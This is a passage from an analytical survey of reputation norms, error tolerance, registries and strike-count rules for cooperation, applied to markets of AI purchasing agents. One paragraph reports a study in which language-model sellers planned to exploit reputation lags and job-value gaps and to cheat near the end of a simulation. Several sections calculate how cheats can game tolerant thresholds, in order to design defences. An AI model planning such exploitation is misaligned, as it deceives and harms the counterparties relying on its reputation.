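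With 1 per cent assessment errors, agents that use simple standing receive help 98 per cent of the time and give it equally often, so each earns 0.98(b − c). An unconditional helper among them never refuses anyone by mistake, so it receives help 99 per cent of the time and earns 0.99b − c. Compared with the others, it gains 0.01b and loses 0.02c, so it does better whenever b is more than twice c. The threshold for b/c is still close to 2 if the error rate is 5 per cent.

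The simulations used a benefit of five times the cost, a ratio at which unconditional helpers should be able to invade a population using simple standing. A single unconditional helper took over such a population with a probability of about 10 per cent, against the 2 per cent expected if strategies made no difference to earnings, so the two studies agree on this first step. A single defector then displaced the helpers with a probability of 67 per cent. After that, an agent using simple standing had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of winning the population back.

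How well L5 performs also depends on the test. In the simulations, unconditional helpers and defectors each had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of displacing it, which fits its wide stable range in the analysis. But it was in use only 0.5 per cent of the time, because it almost never displaced a population of defectors. Operators who can launch a marketplace with a norm in place may care more about whether the norm holds than about whether it could have arisen among defectors. If it collapsed, though, they could not count on it to return.

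The earlier of the two stability papers finds that simple standing can be stable over a wider range of b/c than 1 to 2. It compares all 16 rules that use only the donor's act and the recipient's label, and finds that three can resist every other rule when agents judge separately. One labels everybody bad, so agents help only by mistake. Another is shunning, under which helping is also rare. Only the third, simple standing, produces high cooperation. At an assessment error rate of 10 per cent, it is stable when b is three times c but not when b is 20 times c.

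The results differ because they involve different lenient rivals. In that paper, the rival tries to label everyone good but makes assessment errors like everyone else, so it sometimes refuses to help a good agent and damages its own label. An agent that helps everyone makes no assessments, so it avoids these errors. Operators could easily build such an agent, so the narrower range is the safer guide for a market.

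### Agents that err at different rates

All of these models give every agent the same error rate. Purchasing agents built on different AI models, with different tools for checking deliveries, would make mistakes at different rates. In *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, Le and Baek (2025) give each agent its own rate of assessment errors, with the rates spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent, where 50 per cent means assigning labels at random.

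Under L1 to L5, agents that make more errors regard fewer of the others as good. For simple standing, the share that an observer regards as good is roughly (3 − 2σ)/4, where σ is its error rate. This share falls from 75 per cent for an observer that never errs to 50 per cent for one that guesses. Even the observer that never errs regards a quarter of the population as bad, although no agent in the model is trying to cheat. It labels agents bad when it sees them refuse others that it knows to be good. An operator therefore cannot remove the effect of other agents' mistakes by improving its own agent's judgement.

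Careless judges also lose some of their own standing. In Le and Baek's approximation for two agents using simple standing, the highest rating an agent can receive from the other is 75 per cent if it never misjudges anyone and 65 per cent if it labels at random. The rating falls because the agent's mistaken refusals look unjustified to others.

L8 has the opposite pattern. Accurate observers regard almost everyone as bad, while careless ones mistakenly regard some agents as good and help them. Le and Baek conclude that L8 may be the best protected of the eight against assessment errors, because it heavily penalises agents that make them. This only weakly supports using L8 in a market, because the penalty falls on agents that help too often, and the accurate agents that do better under it would hardly trade with anyone. The assumed errors also average 25 per cent, which is much larger than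 in the other studies.

### Shared labels from an institution

The most direct remedy is to have one source issue the labels. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) models a simple version in which one randomly chosen member of a group judges each act and broadcasts the result. All members adopt that judgement, even when it is mistaken, which happens 2 per cent of the time. Because members of the group cannot disagree, stern judging works again.

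Mistakes affect donors differently when agents judge separately than when they share one observer's judgement. If 50 agents judge an act separately and each errs 2 per cent of the time, one of them will get it wrong on average, and the donor may lose one customer. If a single observer with the same error rate judges for all 50, they will all be wrong about one act in 50 on average, and the donor of that act loses all its customers until its next good act. The average number of wrong labels is the same in both cases before any disagreement spreads.

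An institution also needs agents to accept its labels, because agents who weigh the same reports differently can still disagree. But partial acceptance would reduce disagreement a good deal. Suppose agents use stern judging with 1 per cent errors, and after one act in ten they all replace their own label for the donor with the registry's. Under the earlier equation with this step added, disagreement settles at 13 per cent instead of 50. If they replace their labels after every second act, it settles at 2 per cent.

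These figures measure agreement and would be the same if the registry's labels were wrong. Random mistakes are less harmful than consistent ones, because the registry labels the donor again after its next act and may get it right. But if the registry's software cannot read one supplier's delivery receipts, it will mislabel that supplier after every job, however good the work is. If agents judged separately, some would probably read the receipts correctly, and their disagreement with the others would be a warning sign that is missing when every agent copies the registry.

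### Gossip

Agents can also reach agreement by comparing opinions. According to *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, earlier work by Ohtsuki and colleagues found that gossip withstands random mistakes in what agents tell each other, as long as they communicate for enough rounds.

Gossip can improve accuracy as well as agreement if the witnesses are independent. If five agents each see a delivery and each has a 5 per cent chance of misreading it, a majority will be wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time. But if one agent sees the delivery and the other four repeat its account, the majority will be wrong 5 per cent of the time, and each error will appear to have five witnesses. An agent needs to know whether a report is first-hand to benefit from gossip.

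People do not always give priority to their own observations. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which gossip greatly changed participants' beliefs and brought their behaviour into line, even though all of them had seen the same interaction. This is useful when the gossip is right, but gossip can also lead an accurate witness to give up a correct belief. More rounds of communication do not obviously protect against deliberate lies, since a liar can repeat the same false report in each round.

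### Judging agents by how others treat them

The third remedy needs no institution or messages. In the models covered so far, observers update only the donor's label. Kobe University (2026) describes a theoretical study by the social psychologist Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues in which observers also update the recipient's label. Under the rule they call recipient image scoring, observers label an agent good when it receives help and bad when a donor refuses to help it.

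Updating both parties' reputations after an interaction could immediately end the disagreement among the four agents in the first example. If A wrongly regards B as bad and C then helps B, A takes C's help as evidence that B is good. Tham and colleagues tested more than a million combinations of norms on a supercomputer and found 61 that were evolutionarily stable and led to high cooperation, all of which included some form of update for both parties. The result therefore applies to more than one rule, but it does not show that people or software agents judge in this way.

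The rule can also spread one agent's mistake to the whole group. If B's next donor is A instead of C or D, A refuses, and the others now label B bad because A refused it. With four agents, the chance of this is one in three. In a large group where everyone sees every act, the chance roughly equals the share of agents that already regard the recipient as bad. If 2 per cent misjudge an agent, there is a 2 per cent chance that its next encounter leads everyone to label it bad and a 98 per cent chance that it leads everyone to label it good. The observers end up in agreement, but on average as many of them are wrong as before.

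Once the group has turned against an agent, each new refusal seems to confirm the bad label. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion or bullying among people. The agent can escape only if what it does as a donor is enough to restore its good label before the next refusal, or if somebody helps it despite the bad label.

Purchasing agents would face a further difficulty because they turn down suppliers for many reasons. In the donation game, a discriminator deliberately refuses only when it regards the recipient as bad. A purchaser may refuse an offer because another supplier is cheaper or can deliver sooner. Observers that applied recipient image scoring to such decisions would label honest suppliers bad for losing a bid.

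## Tolerating some bad reports before labelling

In the earlier example, one misread delivery log permanently divided the four agents. A purchaser that tolerated some bad reports before labelling a supplier bad would keep many such errors from leading to a bad label. The main objection is that a supplier that knows the purchaser's limit can cheat up to it. Researchers have studied several forms of tolerance, which differ in how well they protect honest agents and how much cheating they allow.

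### Generosity in judgement and in action

A purchaser can read the complaint about the missing address file and still record the supplier as good, which researchers call assessment generosity. It can instead record the supplier as bad but give it the order anyway, which is action generosity. Schmid, Shati and colleagues added each form to the leading eight norms in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. With assessment generosity of 5 per cent, for example, an agent gives a good label in one of every 20 cases where its norm prescribes a bad one. Agents in the study judged separately and misread 5 per cent of the acts they saw.

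The table shows the results for L1 (standing) in a population with equal numbers of L1 agents, unconditional helpers and defectors.

| | L1 agents regard each other as bad | L1 agents regard defectors as good |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Errors and 5% assessment generosity | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Errors and 5% action generosity | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Assessment generosity nearly doubled the share of defectors with good labels. It also made L1 agents regard each other as bad more often. If A generously labels a defector good and B then refuses to help that defector, A labels B bad for refusing a good agent. The other agents don't know about A's generous label, so it has the same effect as an assessment error. With action generosity, A helps the defector but still regards it as bad, so A has no reason to label B bad for refusing.

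When agents could copy more successful strategies, neither form of generosity helped L1. Defection was in use 65.8 per cent of the time without generosity, 67.0 per cent with action generosity and 78.6 per cent with assessment generosity. L2 (consistent standing) also did best without generosity. Only L7 gained, with its share of the time rising from 24.3 to 27.4 per cent under action generosity, which worked best at a level of about 8 per cent. The other five norms failed at every level of either form. Generosity did increase cooperation in populations where everybody already used the same norm, so an operator that can impose a norm on a whole market has more reason to consider it.

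Generosity works better with image scoring. *The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity* describes a version called Generous Scoring and reports a proof that once everybody uses it, no agent can gain by switching to another norm. The right amount of generosity follows from what a good label is worth. If donors always help good recipients and help bad ones with probability g, a good label is worth b(1 − g), and earning it costs c. The two are equal when

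g = 1 − c/b,

which is 0.8 with b = 5 and c = 1, as in the generous version of tit-for-tat. At this level a cheat gains nothing and loses nothing. If g is any higher, agents do better by never helping, so an operator that overestimates b will set a level that rewards cheating.

Schmid, Shati and colleagues suggest that generosity fails under the leading eight because a donor who helps a bad recipient gives up some payoff and may also lose its good label, whereas under image scoring any help earns a good label. This explanation fits L2 and stern judging better than L1, which lets a good donor help bad recipients without penalty. Under L1, the help that defectors receive may be a more important reason for the failure.

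Giving some work to badly rated agents also produces new evidence about them. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulates agents that choose a peer, use it and then rate it. When agents chose peers at random or in proportion to their scores, low-rated peers still got some work, and the resulting ratings exposed almost all the liars. The F1 scores for detection were 1.00 and 0.94, where 1 means that every liar was detected and no other agent was wrongly flagged.

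### Scores with a threshold

An agent can also tolerate mistakes by keeping a running score for each other agent. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, by Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, each observer adds one point when it judges an act good under its norm and subtracts one when it judges the act bad. In the main simulations, scores ranged from −5 to 5, and observers treated an agent as good if its score was 0 or higher.

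A supplier with a score of 5 drops to 4 after one misread delivery and keeps its good label. Starting from 5, it would need six bad assessments in a row to fall below 0. If observers misjudge 5 per cent of an honest supplier's jobs at random, the supplier has a bad label less than a millionth of the time, compared with 5 per cent of the time under a label that records only the last act.

New agents lack this protection because they start at 0, the lowest good score, and one bad assessment takes them below the threshold. A scale also can't correct consistent mistakes, such as the unreadable receipts described earlier. Even an agent with the highest score would stay in good standing for only five such jobs.

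When errors are random, scores greatly reduce disagreement. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues simulated recovery from a single disagreement with scores from −3 to 3. Under stern judging, recovery took about 1.3 interactions per member, or roughly 65 in a group of 50, compared with the 175 reported earlier for two labels. In large groups, agents usually resolved the disagreement before it caused anyone to refuse help.

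Scores also changed which norms could compete with unconditional helpers and defectors. At an error rate of 5 per cent, L1, L2 and L7 were each used more than 80 per cent of the time, and L8 (judging) almost 70 per cent. With two labels instead of scores, only L2 had exceeded 80 per cent. Cooperation under L1, L2 and L7 reached almost 90 per cent, and was still about 85 per cent when the error rate doubled.

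Simple standing, L4, L5 and stern judging still lost to defectors, which can gain points under these norms by refusing each other. A longer scale doesn't help, because these norms count such refusals as good. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues call norms that let defectors gain points this way "gullible". Under L1, L2, L7 and L8, a defector whose score has fallen below 0 loses a point for every refusal, whoever the recipient is, and can recover only through observers' mistakes.

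A moderate range of scores worked best. Cooperation was higher with somewhat fewer than the 11 levels from −5 to 5, because on a long scale agents keep helping a defector for too long before its score falls below the threshold. But L2 did badly with very few levels, its share falling from 89 per cent with two labels to 46 per cent with scores of −1, 0 and 1. The exact threshold mattered less, and thresholds from −2 to 4 on the 11-level scale gave similar results.

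### Look twice, forgive once

*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule called "look twice, forgive once". An observer looks at two of an agent's past acts, chosen at random, and judges each by the observer's norm. The observer gives the agent a good label if at least one act was good.

Suppose that errors make a fraction e of a reliable agent's acts look bad. An observer that judges the agent on a single act will wrongly label the agent bad with probability e. If the observer checks two acts and applies the label only when both look bad, the probability falls to e², provided the errors are independent. With e = 5 per cent, the risk falls from one in 20 to one in 400.

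The rule also lets more bad agents through. An agent that defects half the time passes 50 per cent of the time with one look and 75 per cent (1 − 0.5²) with two, because one good report is enough. If observers mistake 5 per cent of refusals for help, an agent that never helps passes 5 per cent of the time with one look and nearly 10 per cent with two.

Checking two acts without forgiving a bad one would be worse for honest agents than checking only one. An observer that requires both acts to be good condemns the reliable agent almost 10 per cent of the time, because it has two chances to find an error. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that this strict rule did worse against unconditional helpers and defectors than checking one act did, under every norm they tried.

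The tolerant version largely removes the weakness of image scoring described earlier. With 1 per cent errors of each type, discriminators that look at one act give good labels to only 34 per cent of agents. If they look at two acts and forgive one bad one, the share settles at 99.96 per cent. A justified refusal still looks bad, but the donor rarely loses its good label because the observer will probably see a good act too. Unconditional helpers then have almost no advantage over discriminators.

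Stern judging improves for a similar reason, even when agents judge separately. Suppose each agent independently regards a share u of the others as bad, and there are no new errors. An act looks bad to an observer whenever the observer and the donor disagree about the recipient. This happens with probability 2u(1 − u). With one look, that probability is the new share of bad labels, so a share of 2 per cent grows to 3.9 per cent, then 7.5, and eventually approaches 50. With two looks, an observer labels a donor bad only if both acts look bad, so the new share is [2u(1 − u)]², and 2 per cent falls to 0.15 per cent.

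With errors of 2 per cent and b five times c, agents that used the rule were willing to help each other in more than 99.8 per cent of encounters, whether the norm was image scoring, simple standing, stern judging or shunning. When some agents used image scoring and others stern judging, cooperation among discriminators stayed above 97.5 per cent. This tolerance of mixed norms would help in a market where operators choose their own. But under stern judging, a few agents that look twice cannot displace a population of defectors, because too many defectors pass as good.

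### Why looking more often adds little

Michel-Mata and colleagues let agents choose how many acts to look at, from two to ten, with no penalty for looking at more. The required share of good acts stayed fixed. The population usually settled on the smallest number available, or occasionally on a mixture of the two smallest.

One reason is that two looks already achieve almost full cooperation, so further looks can add less than a percentage point. Another is that agents that look more often are easier to exploit. An agent that refuses one job in five passes "at least one good act in two" 96 per cent of the time and "at least five in ten" 99.4 per cent of the time. The larger sample shows more reliably that the agent cooperates more than half the time, so the agent can refuse a fifth of its jobs and almost always keep a good label. Corina Tarnita, one of the researchers, called information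 "a double-edged sword" in an interview with Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site.

More looks did let cooperation establish itself from a wider range of starting populations, and agents sometimes settled on larger samples when errors were very common or help was very valuable. So an operator that sets one rule for a whole market might reasonably choose three or four looks, as long as it also raises the required share of good acts.

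### Adding the purchaser's own experience

A purchaser that has used a supplier before can compare the supplier's label with its own experience. *Reputation or personal experience?* describes a strategy called tolerant integrated reciprocity, in which an agent refuses to help only if the partner has defected against it before and also has a bad reputation. In simulations, this strategy sustained cooperation under more norms than reputation alone did, and combining it with the standing norm was especially robust when errors were common.

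*A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) separates regular partners from strangers. Each agent sees how the others in its small neighbourhood behave there, and knows everyone else only by a public label. All labels follow image scoring. Agents that copy a regular partner's last act and help strangers only if they have good labels can resist both unconditional helpers and defectors, provided neither type of encounter is too common. With one regular partner, this is possible whenever b/c exceeds the threshold given earlier for simple standing under public assessment.

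The researchers then varied how agents treat a regular partner with a good label but a bad last act, or the reverse. Cooperation was highest when agents refused to cooperate only if both the label and the last act were bad. In most cases, forgiving a bad act increased cooperation more than forgiving a bad label.

Defectors could exploit this tolerance only under some conditions. With error rates of 1.25 per cent, the most forgiving rule produced the most cooperation and still resisted defectors at some balance of regular and other encounters. With error rates of 20 per cent and only one regular partner, it failed because defectors often got good labels by accident and their partner then helped them. It worked again with two regular partners, because the two honest agents helped each other often enough to earn more than the defector. Generosity that ignored the label made defectors harder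 to resist, since they benefited from it even when both signals were bad.

The two signals protect an honest supplier only if they can fail separately. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, an outage during a job for a regular partner produces a bad act and usually a bad label, so the partner refuses to help despite its tolerance. The supplier can recover its label by helping someone else. A registry would create the same problem if it counted the purchaser's own complaint in the score that the purchaser later consults. The purchaser should exclude its own reports from that score before treating the two signals as separate evidence.

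An agent might also treat one group well and cheat the other. Suppose half of a supplier's jobs are for regular partners, and it fails all of those but serves every stranger. With b = 5 and c = 1, it earns 2 per round instead of the 4 it would earn by serving everyone, because its failures give it a bad label half of the time. But if regular partners never reported failures, the supplier would keep its good label, its partners would continue to forgive it, and it would earn 4.5. The tolerance is therefore safe only if regular partners report failures to the public record.

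For the address-checking job, none of this helps, because the purchaser has never dealt with the supplier.

### What a known tolerance is worth to a cheat

Most of the studies above test tolerance against agents that always help or never help. A more capable cheat would help often enough to pass and refuse the rest of the time. Under "look twice, forgive once", an agent that helps with probability p has a good label with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If everyone else is good and there are no errors, it earns

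b[1 − (1 − p)²] − cp.

This exceeds the b − c that an honest agent earns when the share of refusals, 1 − p, is between zero and c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent gains by refusing fewer than one job in five, and it earns most by refusing one in ten. Michel-Mata and colleagues found the same range in their simulations, where agents that helped more than 80 but less than 100 per cent of the time could invade.

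The same calculation gives a cheat's best strategy under other rules. In the table, the reliable agent looks bad in 5 per cent of its acts, and an agent that always helps earns 4.

| Rule for a good label | Reliable agent labelled bad | Agent that helps half of the time labelled good | Cheat's best rate of helping | Cheat's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look, must be good | 5% | 50% | 100% | 4.00 |
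| Two looks, at least one good | 0.25% | 75% | 90% | 4.05 |
| Ten looks, at least five good | under 0.001% | 62% | about 80% | 4.17 |
| Score from −5 to 5, at least 0 | under 0.001% | 55% | about 70% | 4.27 |

The objection is correct for every tolerant rule in the table, but a cheat gains only about 1 per cent under "look twice, forgive once". The 11-level score protects honest agents far better, but it also lets a cheat gain the most. Under it, a supplier could fail three jobs in ten and still have a good label more than 99 per cent of the time. The simulations by Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues didn't include a cheat of this kind, so their high cooperation rates don't show that the scores can withstand one. With scores of −1, 0 and 1, the cheat's gain falls to about 1 per cent.

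A few strict judges can remove the gain from partial cheating. If a share s of purchasers check two of a supplier's acts and require both to be good, always helping is the best strategy once s reaches c/(2b), which is 10 per cent here. With a 5 per cent error rate, this raises an honest supplier's average chance of rejection only from 0.25 to 1.2 per cent. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that mixtures of tolerant and strict judges resisted partial cheats at every rate of helping they tested. A single purchaser could get the same effect by applying the strict rule to a random tenth of its decisions.

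Tolerating some bad reports does not make cooperation safe against every strategy. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* shows that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when observers form statistically independent opinions, as they do in Michel-Mata and colleagues' model. This holds even with more than two grades of reputation. An observer whose opinions are unrelated to the donor's cannot tell whether the donor refused bad recipients or refused at random, so a rival strategy only has to help at the right average rate.

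Scores without an upper limit leave more room for abuse. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives each agent a reputation for truthful reporting that starts at 2/3, as if it had already made two valid reports and one false one. A report triggers verification by itself only if the reporting agent's reputation is at least 2/3. One false report takes a new agent down to 1/2, and two valid reports bring it back. If valid and false reports count equally, an agent with 50 valid reports can file 25 false ones in a row before it falls below the threshold. It can also lie in just under a third of its reports indefinitely. Counting each false report five times would reduce that share to about 9 per cent. On the scale from −5 to 5, by contrast, no amount of earlier good conduct protects an agent from six consecutive bad assessments.

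These calculations assume that all jobs are the same size. Suppose instead that one job in ten costs the supplier 5 rather than 1, and the supplier refuses only those jobs. Under "look twice, forgive once", it saves 0.5 per round on average and loses 0.05 through its label, so its net gain is 0.45, nine times as large as before. Weighting reports by the value of the job would reduce the incentive to refuse costly jobs.

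AI agents may look for such openings without instruction. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examined the plans of sellers run by language models in a simulated market that relied only on reputation. About 23 per cent showed an intention to exploit differences in value between sales, and 16 per cent to exploit the delay before a seller's reputation reflects its conduct. The sellers may not have carried out all of these plans. Every seller planned to cheat towards the end of the simulation, and stricter thresholds would not deter this because the sellers would soon have no use for a good label.

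## Permanent labels and blocked recovery

Most of the rules described so far let an agent earn back a good label. A registry could instead exclude an agent permanently once its bad reports exceed a fixed number. This risks excluding honest agents, which also collect bad reports through errors. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) makes the strongest case that permanent labels can still sustain cooperation.

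### The case for counting strikes

In this model, an agent's record is the number of times it has defected. Newcomers start at zero. An agent with K defections has a bad record for life, whatever it does afterwards. When two agents meet, they see each other's records and cooperate if both have fewer than K defections and defect otherwise.

This rule needs less information than standing, because a strike count depends only on what the agent itself did.

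Strike counts are also hard to manipulate with fake praise. If good conduct could repair a record, an operator could have two of its agents trade with each other and report success every time. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, point out that rules based on repentance break down if agents can forge records of cooperation. They cite research on online book reviews, in which the rare one-star reviews carried a lot of weight with buyers. Its explanation was that an author can cheaply post many five-star reviews but cannot stop other people from posting bad ones. (Agents must also be unable to erase their strikes, or cooperation fails.)

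The five-strike rule can also withstand some competition from a stricter one. In one simulation, 95 per cent of agents excluded others after five strikes and 5 per cent after one. The stricter agents earned more at first because they defected against partners that cooperated with them. They soon had so many strikes that no one would cooperate with them, and they died out.

### One strike or two

After each round, an agent stays in the market with probability γ, and newcomers replace those that leave. With γ = 0.8, an agent stays for five rounds on average. When an agent intends to cooperate, the record shows a defection with probability ε, either because the agent failed to carry out its intention or because the act was misrecorded.

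Suppose that a single strike makes a record bad, and let μ now stand for the share of agents in good standing. Two groups will be in good standing next round. Newcomers make up a share 1 − γ of the population. The others are agents that were in good standing, met a partner in good standing, had their cooperation recorded correctly and stayed in the market. Their share is γ(1 − ε)μ². In a steady state, the total must equal μ:

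μ = 1 − γ + γ(1 − ε)μ².

With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, this becomes μ = 0.2 + 0.784μ², so about a quarter of agents (μ ≈ 0.25) are in good standing. Cooperation requires two such agents, so it occurs in about 6 per cent of encounters.

The 2 per cent error rate causes little of this damage directly. Most of it occurs because an agent in good standing that meets a bad partner defects, as the rule requires, and gets a strike for it. Image scoring has the same fault, but here the bad label is permanent. If all agents start in good standing, 98 per cent are still in good standing after one round, 87 per cent after four and 45 per cent after eight.

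With two strikes, an agent can keep its good standing after one error or one justified refusal, and the share of agents in good standing depends on the records the population starts with. A population that starts with clean records settles at 98.6 per cent in good standing. One that starts with only bad records settles at 64.7 per cent, because bad partners are common enough that many agents get a second strike. It recovers this far only because newcomers arrive with clean records.

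An unstable steady state lies between these two outcomes, at 91.8 per cent. Suppose a population has settled at 98.6 per cent when a faulty registry update gives permanent bad labels to randomly chosen agents in good standing. If the update mislabels 9 per cent of the agents in good standing, the population eventually returns to 98.6 per cent. If it mislabels 10 per cent, the population falls to 64.7 per cent and stays there, even though the error is never repeated and all the mislabelled agents eventually leave.

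### What agents stand to gain and lose

These shares assume that agents follow the rule. Whether they want to depends on the payoffs of the game. Clark and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents choose at the same time, and set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual defection at 0:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −l |
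| Agent defects | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from cheating a partner that cooperates, and l is the loss from cooperating with a partner that defects.

Suppose two agents each agree to do half of a job. Each half costs 10. The finished job is worth 12 to each agent, and a half-finished one is worth 2.5 to each. If both work, they earn 2 each. If only one works, it loses 7.5 and its partner earns 2.5. Dividing these payoffs by 2 puts them on the table's scale and gives g = 0.25 and l = 3.75. An agent gains little by cheating but loses a lot if it works and its partner doesn't.

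Two temptations could undermine the rule. An agent with a clean record might cheat because it can afford a strike. The strike costs it something only if it stays long enough to reach K strikes, which happens with probability 1 − μ. In that case, it loses an average of 1/[1 − (1 − ε)μ] rounds in good standing, each worth μ. Cooperation could also have produced a strike by mistake, which reduces the difference by a factor of 1 − ε. The agent therefore cooperates only if

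g < (1 − ε)(1 − μ)μ / [1 − (1 − ε)μ].

An agent one strike from exclusion has the opposite temptation. If it meets a bad partner, the rule tells it to defect and lose its good standing for ever. It might prefer to cooperate, at a cost of l, to protect its record. It will follow the rule only if l is greater than the value of remaining in good standing:

l > γ(1 − ε)μ / [1 − γ(1 − ε)μ].

*Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky) proves that these two conditions are enough for every agent to follow the rule. The table applies them to γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02.

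| Strikes for a bad record | Starting records | Agents in good standing | Encounters with cooperation | g must be below | l must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 25% | 6% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | all bad | 65% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 2 | all clean | 98.6% | 97% | 0.41 | 3.40 |
| 3 | any | 99.96% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 3.62 |

The shared job, with g = 0.25 and l = 3.75, meets both conditions only with two strikes. With one strike, three quarters of potential partners are bad, so good standing is worth too little to protect. With three strikes, almost every agent would be in good standing if all of them followed the rule, but a newcomer would have no reason to follow it. A newcomer has only a 0.04 per cent chance of staying long enough to reach a third strike, so it loses almost nothing by a first offence.

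The right number of strikes therefore depends on how long agents stay. If they stayed for 1,000 rounds on average instead of five, the two-strike rule would leave 0.2 per cent of them in good standing. A registry that set a strike limit when its agents were new would have to raise it as they aged.

### The ceiling on cooperation

When agents stay for a long time and errors are rare, the two conditions become much simpler. The first reduces to g < μ and the second to μ/(1 − μ) < l, or μ < l/(1 + l). Both can hold only if

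g < l/(1 + l).

If g is below this limit, the designer can choose K to bring the share in good standing as close to l/(1 + l) as they want, but no higher. For the shared job, this ceiling is 79 per cent, at which agents cooperate in 62 per cent of encounters. The two-strike population in the table exceeds the ceiling because its agents stay only briefly. An agent that will probably leave soon has less reason to protect its record by cooperating with a bad partner.

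Clark and colleagues prove that the ceiling applies to any rule under which bad records are permanent and agents cooperate only when both are in good standing. This includes a rule based on the share of defections instead of their number. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) report in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* that letting cooperation improve a record doesn't raise the ceiling either.

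A final warning stage can raise cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, Clark and colleagues analyse a rule under which agents with many strikes must cooperate with everyone, including bad partners. The warned agents cannot improve their records, but they collect strikes more slowly because they no longer defect against bad partners. The extra effort also penalises them. When agents stay for a long time and errors are rare, this rule can bring cooperation close to 100 per cent if l > g(1 + g). The shared job easily meets this condition, since g(1 + g) is only 0.31.

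### Why strike counts fail in the donation game

If two agents play the donation game in both directions at once, refusing to help saves c whatever the partner does. Both g and l therefore equal c/(b − c), and l/(1 + l) equals c/b. The condition for cooperation becomes

c/(b − c) < c/b,

which is impossible for any positive c, because b − c is smaller than b. With b = 5 and c = 1, for example, g is 0.25 and would have to be below 0.2.

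Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove a more general result. If g is at least as large as l and a record depends only on the agent's own acts, the only equilibrium in which every agent strictly prefers to follow its strategy is one where nobody ever cooperates. An agent gets the same strike for defecting against a good partner as against a bad one, and in the donation game it also gains the same amount. The better choice is therefore the same with either partner, so agents treat good and bad partners alike and have no reason to want a good record.

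Strike counts work only where l is larger than g. Agents then lose so much by cooperating with a bad partner that they defect, even though they get a strike for it.

Permanent labels can work in the donation game if the registry also records what the partner did. *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, I* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) considers a rule that does not count mutual defection as a strike. With a suitable strike threshold K, this rule can support almost complete cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma when agents stay for a long time and errors are rare.

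Even with a single strike, this change would raise the share of agents in good standing from 25 to 93 per cent when γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. Most of the damage in the original one-strike population thus comes from counting justified refusals. If b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that cheats a good partner gains 0.25 and loses future cooperation worth about 3.4. With the same extra information, a registry could also restore an agent's good standing after a set period of exclusion, so it would not need permanent labels to keep cooperation stable.

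### Groups that cannot recover

A norm that lets agents recover from a bad label can still make the label permanent in practice, if recovery requires conditions that no longer occur. Wei and colleagues found this problem in a group game where each of three agents can contribute 1 to a pool, which is multiplied by a factor R and then shared equally among them. They tested all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and a strategy.

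With R = 2 and error rates of 2 per cent, 656 combinations were cooperative and stable. The number fell to 250 at R = 1.5 and to 128 at R = 1.1. These 128 are the successful norms described earlier. Five of a norm's twelve assessments are the same in all 128, and each of the other seven can be either good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128.

The twelve norms mentioned earlier have a second equilibrium where nearly every agent is labelled bad. Under all twelve, a bad agent that meets two other bad agents stays bad whatever it does. If only one of the others is good, the bad agent stays bad unless it contributes. Under the strictest norms it stays bad even then, and can recover only when both of the others are good.

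A calculation for one of the strictest norms shows how a population gets trapped. Let h be the share of agents with good labels. Following Wei and colleagues, suppose that observers wrongly give a bad label 5 per cent of the time and a good label 0.01 per cent of the time. Assume also that agents never fail to contribute when they mean to. When h is small, it changes in each round by approximately

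0.95h²(1 − h) − 0.05h + 0.0001.

The first term represents bad agents that meet two good ones and recover. The second represents good agents mistakenly labelled bad, and the third represents bad agents mistakenly labelled good. If 10 per cent of agents are good, about 0.9 per cent of the population recovers in a round and 0.5 per cent loses its good label, so h rises. If 2 per cent are good, about 0.04 per cent recovers and 0.1 per cent loses its good label. Mistaken good labels add only 0.01 per cent, so h falls.

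The tipping point is at about 5 per cent good labels. The share of good labels climbs to 94 per cent if it starts above that point and falls to 0.2 per cent if it starts below, even with the same agents, norm and error rates. The fall can happen without any agent cheating. If a temporary fault pushes the population below the tipping point, repairing the fault does not bring the good labels back.

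When agents interact in pairs, a bad agent needs to meet only one good agent to recover, so the first term becomes 0.95h(1 − h). If 2 per cent of agents are good, about 1.9 per cent of the population recovers in a round and 0.1 per cent loses its good label, and recoveries still outnumber losses however few good agents remain.

In Glynatsi and colleagues' model, pairs with shared labels have a single equilibrium because the equation for the change in h is quadratic. Occasional errors make the change positive when nobody is good and negative when everybody is, so a quadratic can equal zero only once in between. In groups of three, the equation is cubic and can equal zero three times. The argument for pairs assumes two labels, so it does not apply to the two-strike rule, which distinguishes three kinds of record (clean, one strike and bad) and has three steady states even in pairs.

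### False bad labels and false good labels

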